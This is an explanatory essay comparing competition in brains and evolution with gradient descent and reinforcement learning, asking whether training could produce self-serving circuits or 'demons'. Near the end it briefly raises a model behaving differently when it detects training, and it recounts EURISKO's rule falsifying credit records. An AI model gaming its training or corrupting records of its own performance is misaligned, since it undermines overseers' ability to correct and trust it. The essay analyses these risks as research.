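If two types each make up half the population and have fitnesses of 2 and 1, the average fitness is 1.5. The first type's share becomes 1/2 × 2 / 1.5 = 2/3, as before. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) describes the two as closely related, since both reinforce whatever has done better than average.

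Shalizi (2009) explains in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that the simplest replicator equation represents selection without mutation or any other source of variation, so a type that has died out cannot return. The equation multiplies each type's share of the population, so a share of zero stays at zero. Ordinary gradient descent adds to each weight instead, so a weight of zero can change. For example, if the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.02.

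The two kinds of update are still related. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) points out that the replicator equation is a form of gradient descent in a geometry where distance is measured differently. As a result, the size of a type's step depends on its current share of the population. If two types have the same advantage over the average, one with a share of 50 percent gains 50 times as much as one with 1 percent.

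Gradient descent in a layered network can behave similarly. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, a and b, so that its effect depends on a × b. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is then proportional to the other weight. Suppose also that the loss falls by 1 for every unit that a × b rises, and that the step size is 0.1.

| Pathway | a and b before | a and b after one step | a × b before | a × b after |
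|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.0100 | 0.0121 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0400 | 0.0484 |

Both pathways grow by 21 percent, so the strong one gains four times as much. If the two pathways can correct the same error, the strong one may remove most of it before the weak one has grown much. The slopes then shrink and the weak pathway stops growing. This resembles Changeux's model, in which the nerve ending with a head start uses up the supply of μ. If both weights in a pathway are exactly zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent can't change them. Training by small instructed steps can therefore produce competition in which early advantages persist.

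### Weight decay as a weak form of pruning

Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = (1 − η × λ) × old weight − η × slope

Here η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. If η is 0.01 and λ is 0.5, a weight loses 0.5 percent of its value per step. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss falls to 61 percent of its original value after 100 steps and to 0.7 percent after 1,000. A useful weight shrinks less, because the slope pushes it back whenever it becomes too small.

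Weight decay resembles pruning in that connections fade unless something maintains them. But the weights never quite reach zero, and a faded weight can grow again if it becomes useful. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by the same percentage, regardless of whether the connection has been outcompeted by another.

### Rival frequencies in a network that adds

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed competition inside networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11. Networks often solve this problem by arranging the numbers in a circle, which can be done in 29 useful ways, called frequencies. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other, at frequency 2 they sit two places apart, and so on.

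The random starting weights contain faint traces of all 29 circles, but usually only three to five remained after training. Circles with stronger initial traces were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. Ding and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the trace of one circle before training. That circle almost always survived when its trace was much stronger than the others, and rarely when it was much weaker. A program given only each circle's initial strength and early growth could predict with 84 percent accuracy whether it would survive.

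More circles survived when the network had more numbers to represent each input, as one might expect if the circles compete for limited space. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, but the network failed on sums it hadn't seen. As weight decay increased, the number of surviving circles gradually dropped.

The circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle from a trained network, the network couldn't do the task, and with two it still made large errors. Keeping three brought the loss close to zero. In another experiment, they erased all but the strongest frequency before training began. The network regained some of the missing frequencies and finished with four circles. Under a pure replicator equation, the erased frequencies would have stayed absent, so training clearly departs from selection here.

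A process passes Garson's test if a change in one part affects the survival of another. The altered frequencies come close to passing, because what mattered was a frequency's strength relative to the rest. But the researchers reported only what happened to the frequency they changed, not which others disappeared as a result. Their equations for how the circles grow together suggest that some pairs compete and others cooperate, though a good fit doesn't prove that one circle causes another to fade.

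He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found competition at a smaller scale, among frequencies within each neuron. Their main network had 512 neurons and added numbers on a 23-hour clock, for which there are 11 frequencies. Each neuron began with a mixture of all 11 and ended with one. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the winning frequency is the one that starts out large with its input and output waves already well aligned, and that it grows exponentially faster than the others. When the network trained on only some of the sums, it first memorized them. Weight decay later pruned the leftover frequencies as the network learned to solve sums it hadn't seen.

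Different neurons settled on different frequencies and together covered all 11, so none disappeared from the network as a whole. This resembles a muscle in which each fibre keeps a single axon but every motor neuron still has fibres to control. In the networks that Ding and colleagues studied, most frequencies did disappear, possibly because all the circles there had to share one representation of the numbers, while He's neurons each had their own weights for every number.

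Gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee that one frequency will come to dominate the others. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) constructed a one-neuron network that stops responding to any input partway through training. Its weights then stop changing, and its final state contains every frequency in equal measure. This doesn't contradict the result for larger networks.

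## What the brain's record implies for trained networks

Neurons, synapses and patterns of activity have competed in billions of human brains without producing a clear case of a self-serving subsystem. The nearest candidates, such as an epileptic focus or a harmful avoidance habit, either lack evidence on one of the four tests or don't correspond to a single circuit. This may not mean that training is unlikely to produce such parts in artificial networks.

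### How far the reassurance goes

This evidence is weaker than the number of brains makes it look, because all human brains develop under nearly the same genes. They are closer to one design tested billions of times than to billions of designs. If a million cars of one model have never caught fire, a buyer learns a lot about that model but less about a car with a different engine.

Self-serving parts might also exist but be hard to detect. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) illustrates the problem in Geneformer, an artificial network trained on the gene activity of single cells. Disabling two of its features together had only 74 percent of the effect expected from their individual effects, and for three features the figure was 59 percent. A third feature from the same biological pathway typically added very little, because the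 first two already carried most of the information. If brains are similarly redundant, removing a slightly useful or slightly harmful part may have no visible effect. The record is therefore better evidence against parts that do serious damage, which doctors would probably notice, than against parts that do slight harm.

Evolution may also have added safeguards that training lacks. *Design for an Individual*, a 2022 article on how separate organisms combine into larger ones, explains that once the larger individual exists, natural selection favours parts that serve it, even when this reduces their own reproduction. Selection among animals would also have removed learning rules that often produced harmful circuits. Engineers discard training methods that work badly too, but they have had only decades to do this, while evolution has had hundreds of millions of years.

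Neurons in a brain share genes, which favors cooperation among them, and a network's weights have no counterpart to this. But shared genes don't explain why circuits formed within one lifetime also mostly cooperate, so the evidence from those circuits is more relevant to artificial networks.

Two other differences make artificial networks look safer than brains. Their circuits don't copy themselves, so a harmful one can't spread as a tumour does. The circuits also don't compete for supplies, because the computer stores and updates every weight whether or not it is useful. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) qualifies the second point by describing groups of weights as competing for limited influence over what the network represents. Ding and colleagues likewise compared their circles to species that share a fixed amount of resources. In *Pruning as Evolution*, however, a group's fitness reflects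 its contribution during training, so groups gain influence by being useful to the network.

Evidence of a harmful process in the brain wouldn't automatically apply to trained networks either. Even if researchers proved that an epileptic focus sustains itself, the mechanism would involve cells that excite one another until they fire out of control, and ordinary training has no obvious equivalent. But avoidance requires only a learner whose choices affect what it learns from, and some artificial networks fit that description.

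### Does weight decay favour circuits that stay in use?

Pope's argument from pruning might seem to apply to weight decay. If decay spared the connections a network uses, a circuit that kept itself in use might outlast competing circuits.

The usual reply is that gradient descent maintains a weight only if the weight lowers the loss. Suppose, as in the earlier example of weight decay, a connection has a strength of 1, the step size is 0.01 and the decay strength is 0.5.

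| Effect of strengthening the connection | Slope of the loss | Strength after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the loss | −0.5 | 1.000 |
| No effect | 0 | 0.995 |
| Raises the loss | +0.5 | 0.990 |

The harmful connection shrinks twice as fast as the useless one. Under this rule, how often the network uses a connection matters only through its effect on the loss, so a circuit could be active on every example and still fade. Pope's argument works only if use alone protects a circuit, which may be true of some synapses but isn't true here.

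The reply has limits, because the slope describes only small changes to one weight at a time. Suppose two connections with strengths of 3 and −2 feed the same unit, and the task needs a total of 1. The second connection only cancels the first's excess. But weakening either one alone would make the total wrong, so gradient descent leaves both in place. Weight decay gradually moves them towards 0.5 each. Until then, the network keeps a connection it could do without, because the other connection depends on it.

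The slope also reflects only the examples used in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained a small network on coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour offered a shortcut to the right label. The researchers found that three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer represented the digit's shape and one represented its colour. The colour neuron would mislead the network on new images where the colours no longer matched the digits. Much like a rat's turning habit, it persists because it was useful in training, so it fails the fourth test.

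A circuit that planned its own survival would be a more serious problem, but planning takes computation and memory. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay from 2022, argues that a network has a fixed amount of both for each answer, and that if it uses them to compare many possible actions, it has less left for a method that goes straight to a good one. The essay allows for exceptions, such as random mazes, where there may be no shortcut to learn.

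Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that efficient searches don't compare many actions. He said people solve hard problems mainly by breaking them into smaller ones and drawing analogies, which he also counts as search. Others expected networks to combine learned rules of thumb with some searching. The argument that search takes too much computation is weaker for current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so aren't limited to the same fixed amount of computation.

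Training might also favour agent-like parts because they help the whole system. *Selection processes for subagents* considers a system that discovers late in a task which of several situations it faces. If each situation requires a lot of computation that the others don't, and time is short, the system may do better with a separate problem-solving part for each. Such a part would have something like a goal of its own, but it would be self-serving only if pursuing that goal also harmed the whole system and helped the part persist.

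### Demons in imperfect search

Wentworth makes a more general case for self-serving patterns in *Demons in Imperfect Search*. He pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly surface, where lower ground means a lower loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other behind. Over time, it tends to end up beside the bumps that steer it most effectively, including those that steer it away from other bumps. Eventually it may roll along a nearly flat valley with high walls. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon.

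One of his biological examples is a gene that is inherited more often than usual. A parent normally passes on each of its two versions of a gene half the time, but some versions are passed on more often and can spread even if they harm the animal. A gene that causes its carriers to have mostly sons could make a population more and more male until it dies out. A reader objected that a shortage of females should favour the opposite trait, then found that the process can work if the gene is on the Y chromosome, which only males carry.

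A reader suggested another example, an AI program called EURISKO. Written by Douglas Lenat, it discovered rules of thumb and kept track of which ones were useful. One rule gained unearned credit by entering its own name as the creator of other useful rules. This is close to a self-serving subsystem, since the rule was identifiable, gained standing by making the records less accurate, and kept that standing because of what it did. But EURISKO's rules could edit the records that determined their value, while a circuit in an ordinary network can't edit its own slope, which the training program calculates from outside.

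Readers also asked how a demon differs from a local minimum, a dip in the surface where the ball gets stuck. Wentworth replied that any uneven surface can have a dip, but a demon arises only if bumps compete and the more effective ones win. He thought this would require a surface where bumps that steer the ball tend to keep steering it, but he couldn't say exactly which surfaces have this property.

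### The tessellating hills model

In February 2020, a reader of Wentworth's essay built a toy model called "tessellating hills" to see whether demons would form. It has 17 adjustable numbers, x₀ to x₁₆, and gradient descent tries to minimize this loss:

L = −x₀ + ε × (x₁h₁ + x₂h₂ + … + x₁₆h₁₆)

The first term rewards the search for increasing x₀, with no upper limit. Each h is the sum of five random waves, which form a pattern of hills that repeats across the whole space. The constant ε is 0.0025, so the hills are tiny at first.

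The number x₇ sets the height of the hills in pattern 7. If those hills happen to deflect the search towards larger values of x₇, they grow taller and deflect it more strongly. A pattern whose hills don't raise its number in this way stays weak.

The hills can eventually stop progress. Without them, the loss falls by 1 for every unit that x₀ rises. Suppose h₇ rises by 4 over the same distance in some places. The hills there cancel the downward slope when x₇ reaches 100, because 0.0025 × 100 × 4 = 1.

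In the reader's published run, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other numbers wandered. A combination of patterns then began to strengthen itself rapidly. By about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley, although the loss could have kept falling forever in a landscape without hills.

The winning combination arguably passes all four tests. One can follow it through the run, it grows, it halts the search, and it lasts because of how it deflects the search. But the model's creator built the feedback into the loss by multiplying each pattern by its own number, and acknowledged that the model is contrived and provides little evidence about how common demons are.

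It is also unclear whether competition mattered. Another reader cut the model down to a single pattern, which had no rival, and the search could still get stuck. The reader suspected that the search gets stuck on the first slanted ridge it meets. The model's maker pointed to random starts where this didn't happen, but the reader replied that in one of them the ridges lay at an exact right angle to x₀, an accident that should be very rare with more patterns. If the reader is right, the model shows that a trap can grow, but not that traps are selected through competition.

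Real networks have far more than 17 weights, and a search with more directions to move in should get around obstacles more easily. A later run used 1,000 patterns and 10,000 steps, though one run can't settle the question. The person who ran it thought the search was heading for a minimum, while Pope considered the result weak evidence that demons become less common as the number of dimensions grows.

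Evidence from real training is limited too. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) examined how the loss changes along a straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained ones. It left open whether training never meets exotic obstacles or only works well when it doesn't meet them. Studying successful networks can't settle this, because researchers usually discard runs that get stuck. Discarding them is also a safeguard, since, as a commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out, a program can return to a saved copy or start again from a new random point, which a brain can't do.

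### When could selfish parts persist?

*Fruit of Preterition*, a June 2026 essay on "coalitional Darwinism", uses population genetics to work out when parts can harm the whole without selection removing them. It starts from the fact that natural selection is noisy. An animal with a slight advantage may still die young by bad luck. In a population of N, selection can reliably favour a trait only if its advantage, s, is at least about 1/N. Below this level, chance mostly decides whether the trait spreads.

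Suppose a part gains an advantage s over other parts and reduces the fitness of the whole by r × s. The trait can evolve and persist if

1/N(part) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(whole))

- **s** is the part's gain in fitness, so 0.01 means 1 percent more copies per generation.
- **r** is the harm to the whole for each unit that the part gains.
- **N(part)** is the effective number of competing parts.
- **N(whole)** is the effective number of competing wholes.

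The left side requires the gain to be large enough for selection among parts to favour it. The right side requires the harm to be too small for selection among wholes to remove it. With 10,000 parts and 100 wholes, the limits are:

| Harm per unit of gain, r | Smallest gain favoured | Largest gain tolerated | Can selfish gains persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes, between these values |
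| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Yes, in a narrow range |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | No |

For example, if r is 2, a part that gains 0.001 makes the whole lose 0.002. That is well below 0.01, the smallest loss that selection among 100 wholes can act on. The range disappears once r exceeds the ratio of parts to wholes, which is 100 here.

According to the essay, r depends on how the whole is organized. If any single part can stop the whole from working, r is about 1. If many parts do the same job, r may be close to 0, at least until other parts adopt the same selfish trait. Redundancy therefore protects the whole from a bad part, but it also weakens selection against that part.

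The formula requires both the parts and the wholes to replicate. The gain s measures how much faster one type of part multiplies than another, and the noise comes from randomness in how many offspring each part or whole leaves. Ordinary training involves one network whose circuits leave no offspring, so neither N has a clear meaning. The essay calls its biology "an elaborate metaphor for neural networks" and says it will derive the correspondence later. It also acknowledges, of networks of chemical reactions, that persistent lineages of parts would be difficult to identify.

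Training does have noise of its own, because each step estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. Suppose a part's harm produces a true slope of g, the slopes for individual examples have a spread of σ, and each batch contains B examples. After T steps, the steady push amounts to T × g and the accumulated noise to about σ × √(T/B). The push overtakes the noise after roughly

T = σ² / (B × g²)

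steps. If σ is 1 and B is 1,000, a slope of 0.01 stands out after 10 steps, but a slope of 0.0001 takes 100,000. A slightly harmful part could therefore linger for a long time. But noise pushes it up as often as down, so unlike the selfish gene in the formula, it gains no advantage from the harm it does.

### When a model produces its own training data

In the most basic training of language models, the examples come from a fixed collection of text, so no circuit can change what the network will see next. Reinforcement learning makes such influence possible. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch of attempts, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, calls the most important fact about the cycle. Behaviour that earns a reward becomes more common in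 the data, as a successful type does in a population.

The closest parallel to avoidance is a model that never tries a method and so gets no evidence that it works, just as a person who always takes the stairs gets no evidence that the lift is safe. In one common version of the training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score counts only relative to the group's average. As *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) explains, if every attempt fails, all of them equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the only successful method has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. If the method is ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.8 percent.

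Even a successful method can become rare if a model comes to favor another successful one. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this with an effective number of methods, which equals 4 if a model uses four correct methods equally often. If the model comes to use one method 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the effective number drops to about 1.2. The rare methods are more like weakened synapses than pruned ones, because such models generally give every possible attempt some probability.

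*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies that found a similar narrowing. After reinforcement learning, models were more likely to solve a problem on the first try. But with many attempts, they sometimes solved fewer problems than the original models, apparently because they had lost access to less likely solutions.

Learning from its own behaviour doesn't always make a model stubborn. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games played by an ideal player, who weighed earlier beliefs against new evidence exactly. At first, the models changed their approach after a failure about as often as this player did. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made the models more decisive, not more stubborn. Whether a model became stubborn depended on how often the right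 action already succeeded and how much of that success the model experienced in training. This agrees with the avoidance experiments, where fear faded after enough safe exposures.

The loop is tighter when a model's own answers also determine the reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Suppose it answers a question three times, and each time gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. An attempt that gives A matches the majority unless both other attempts give B, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². For B, the chance is 1 − p². If p is 0.6, these chances are 0.84 and 0.64, and training makes A more common. In general, the average push towards A is

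p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

The push is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below, so the more common answer tends to take over. If A is wrong, training still rewards it for being common, so it persists and makes the model less accurate. This nearly passes all four tests, but the thing that persists is a tendency to give a certain answer, which many circuits may produce together. The designers also chose to reward agreement. If they rewarded correct answers instead, A would lose its advantage.

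Self-reinforcing behaviour can eventually lower the reward. In one experiment, *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) trained a language model on only 2,048 mathematics problems. The model's answers became much less varied, and around step 200 training became unstable and the reward began to fall. The experiment then applied policy reheating, which makes the model's choices more varied again. Training resumed stably and the reward stopped falling. The collapse could therefore be corrected, but the correction had to come from outside the self-reinforcing loop.

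In principle, a whole model might also influence its own training, for example by behaving differently when it can tell it is being trained. *Genes did misalignment first* compares this possibility with genes that bias their own inheritance. Competition inside brains provides little evidence about this possibility, because the model would be acting as a whole and no part would need to gain at the expense of the others.

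### The search for self-serving circuits

No known interpretability study from 2025 or 2026 has found a circuit that sustains itself while raising the loss. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, have identified many circuits, but few studies have looked for this kind.

One of the closest results is a theory of which circuits survive training. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks the main directions in which a network's weights are changing. A circuit's direction can remain distinct until training ends, lose its separation from weaker directions, or shrink under weight decay until it is indistinguishable from the background. Circuits that only memorize examples disappear in this last way. The paper calls training "Darwinian selection", with fitness equal to the gap between a circuit's direction and the next one. However, a large gap doesn't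 harm the network, so survival by this measure doesn't mean that a circuit benefits at the network's expense.

The same paper raises a problem for the first test. Researchers have found many circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, but the paper reports detecting only two or three main directions of change during the part of training it covers. It suggests that what interpretability researchers call several circuits may have arisen as a single change spread across the network. Circuits that researchers can separate in the finished model may therefore never have competed as separate units.

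A proper test would be easier in a network than in a brain, because researchers can copy a network exactly. They could remove a suspect circuit from one copy, along with any others that do the same job, and see whether the loss falls. A fall would show that the circuit was harmful, but it might still be a leftover that training had not yet removed. To pass the fourth test, the circuit would also have to fade when researchers blocked its influence on its own training. In reinforcement learning, they could do this by continuing to train one copy with the circuit on its own attempts and another on attempts produced by a model without the circuit. If the circuit lasted only in the first copy, that would show that its effect on the data had kept it there.
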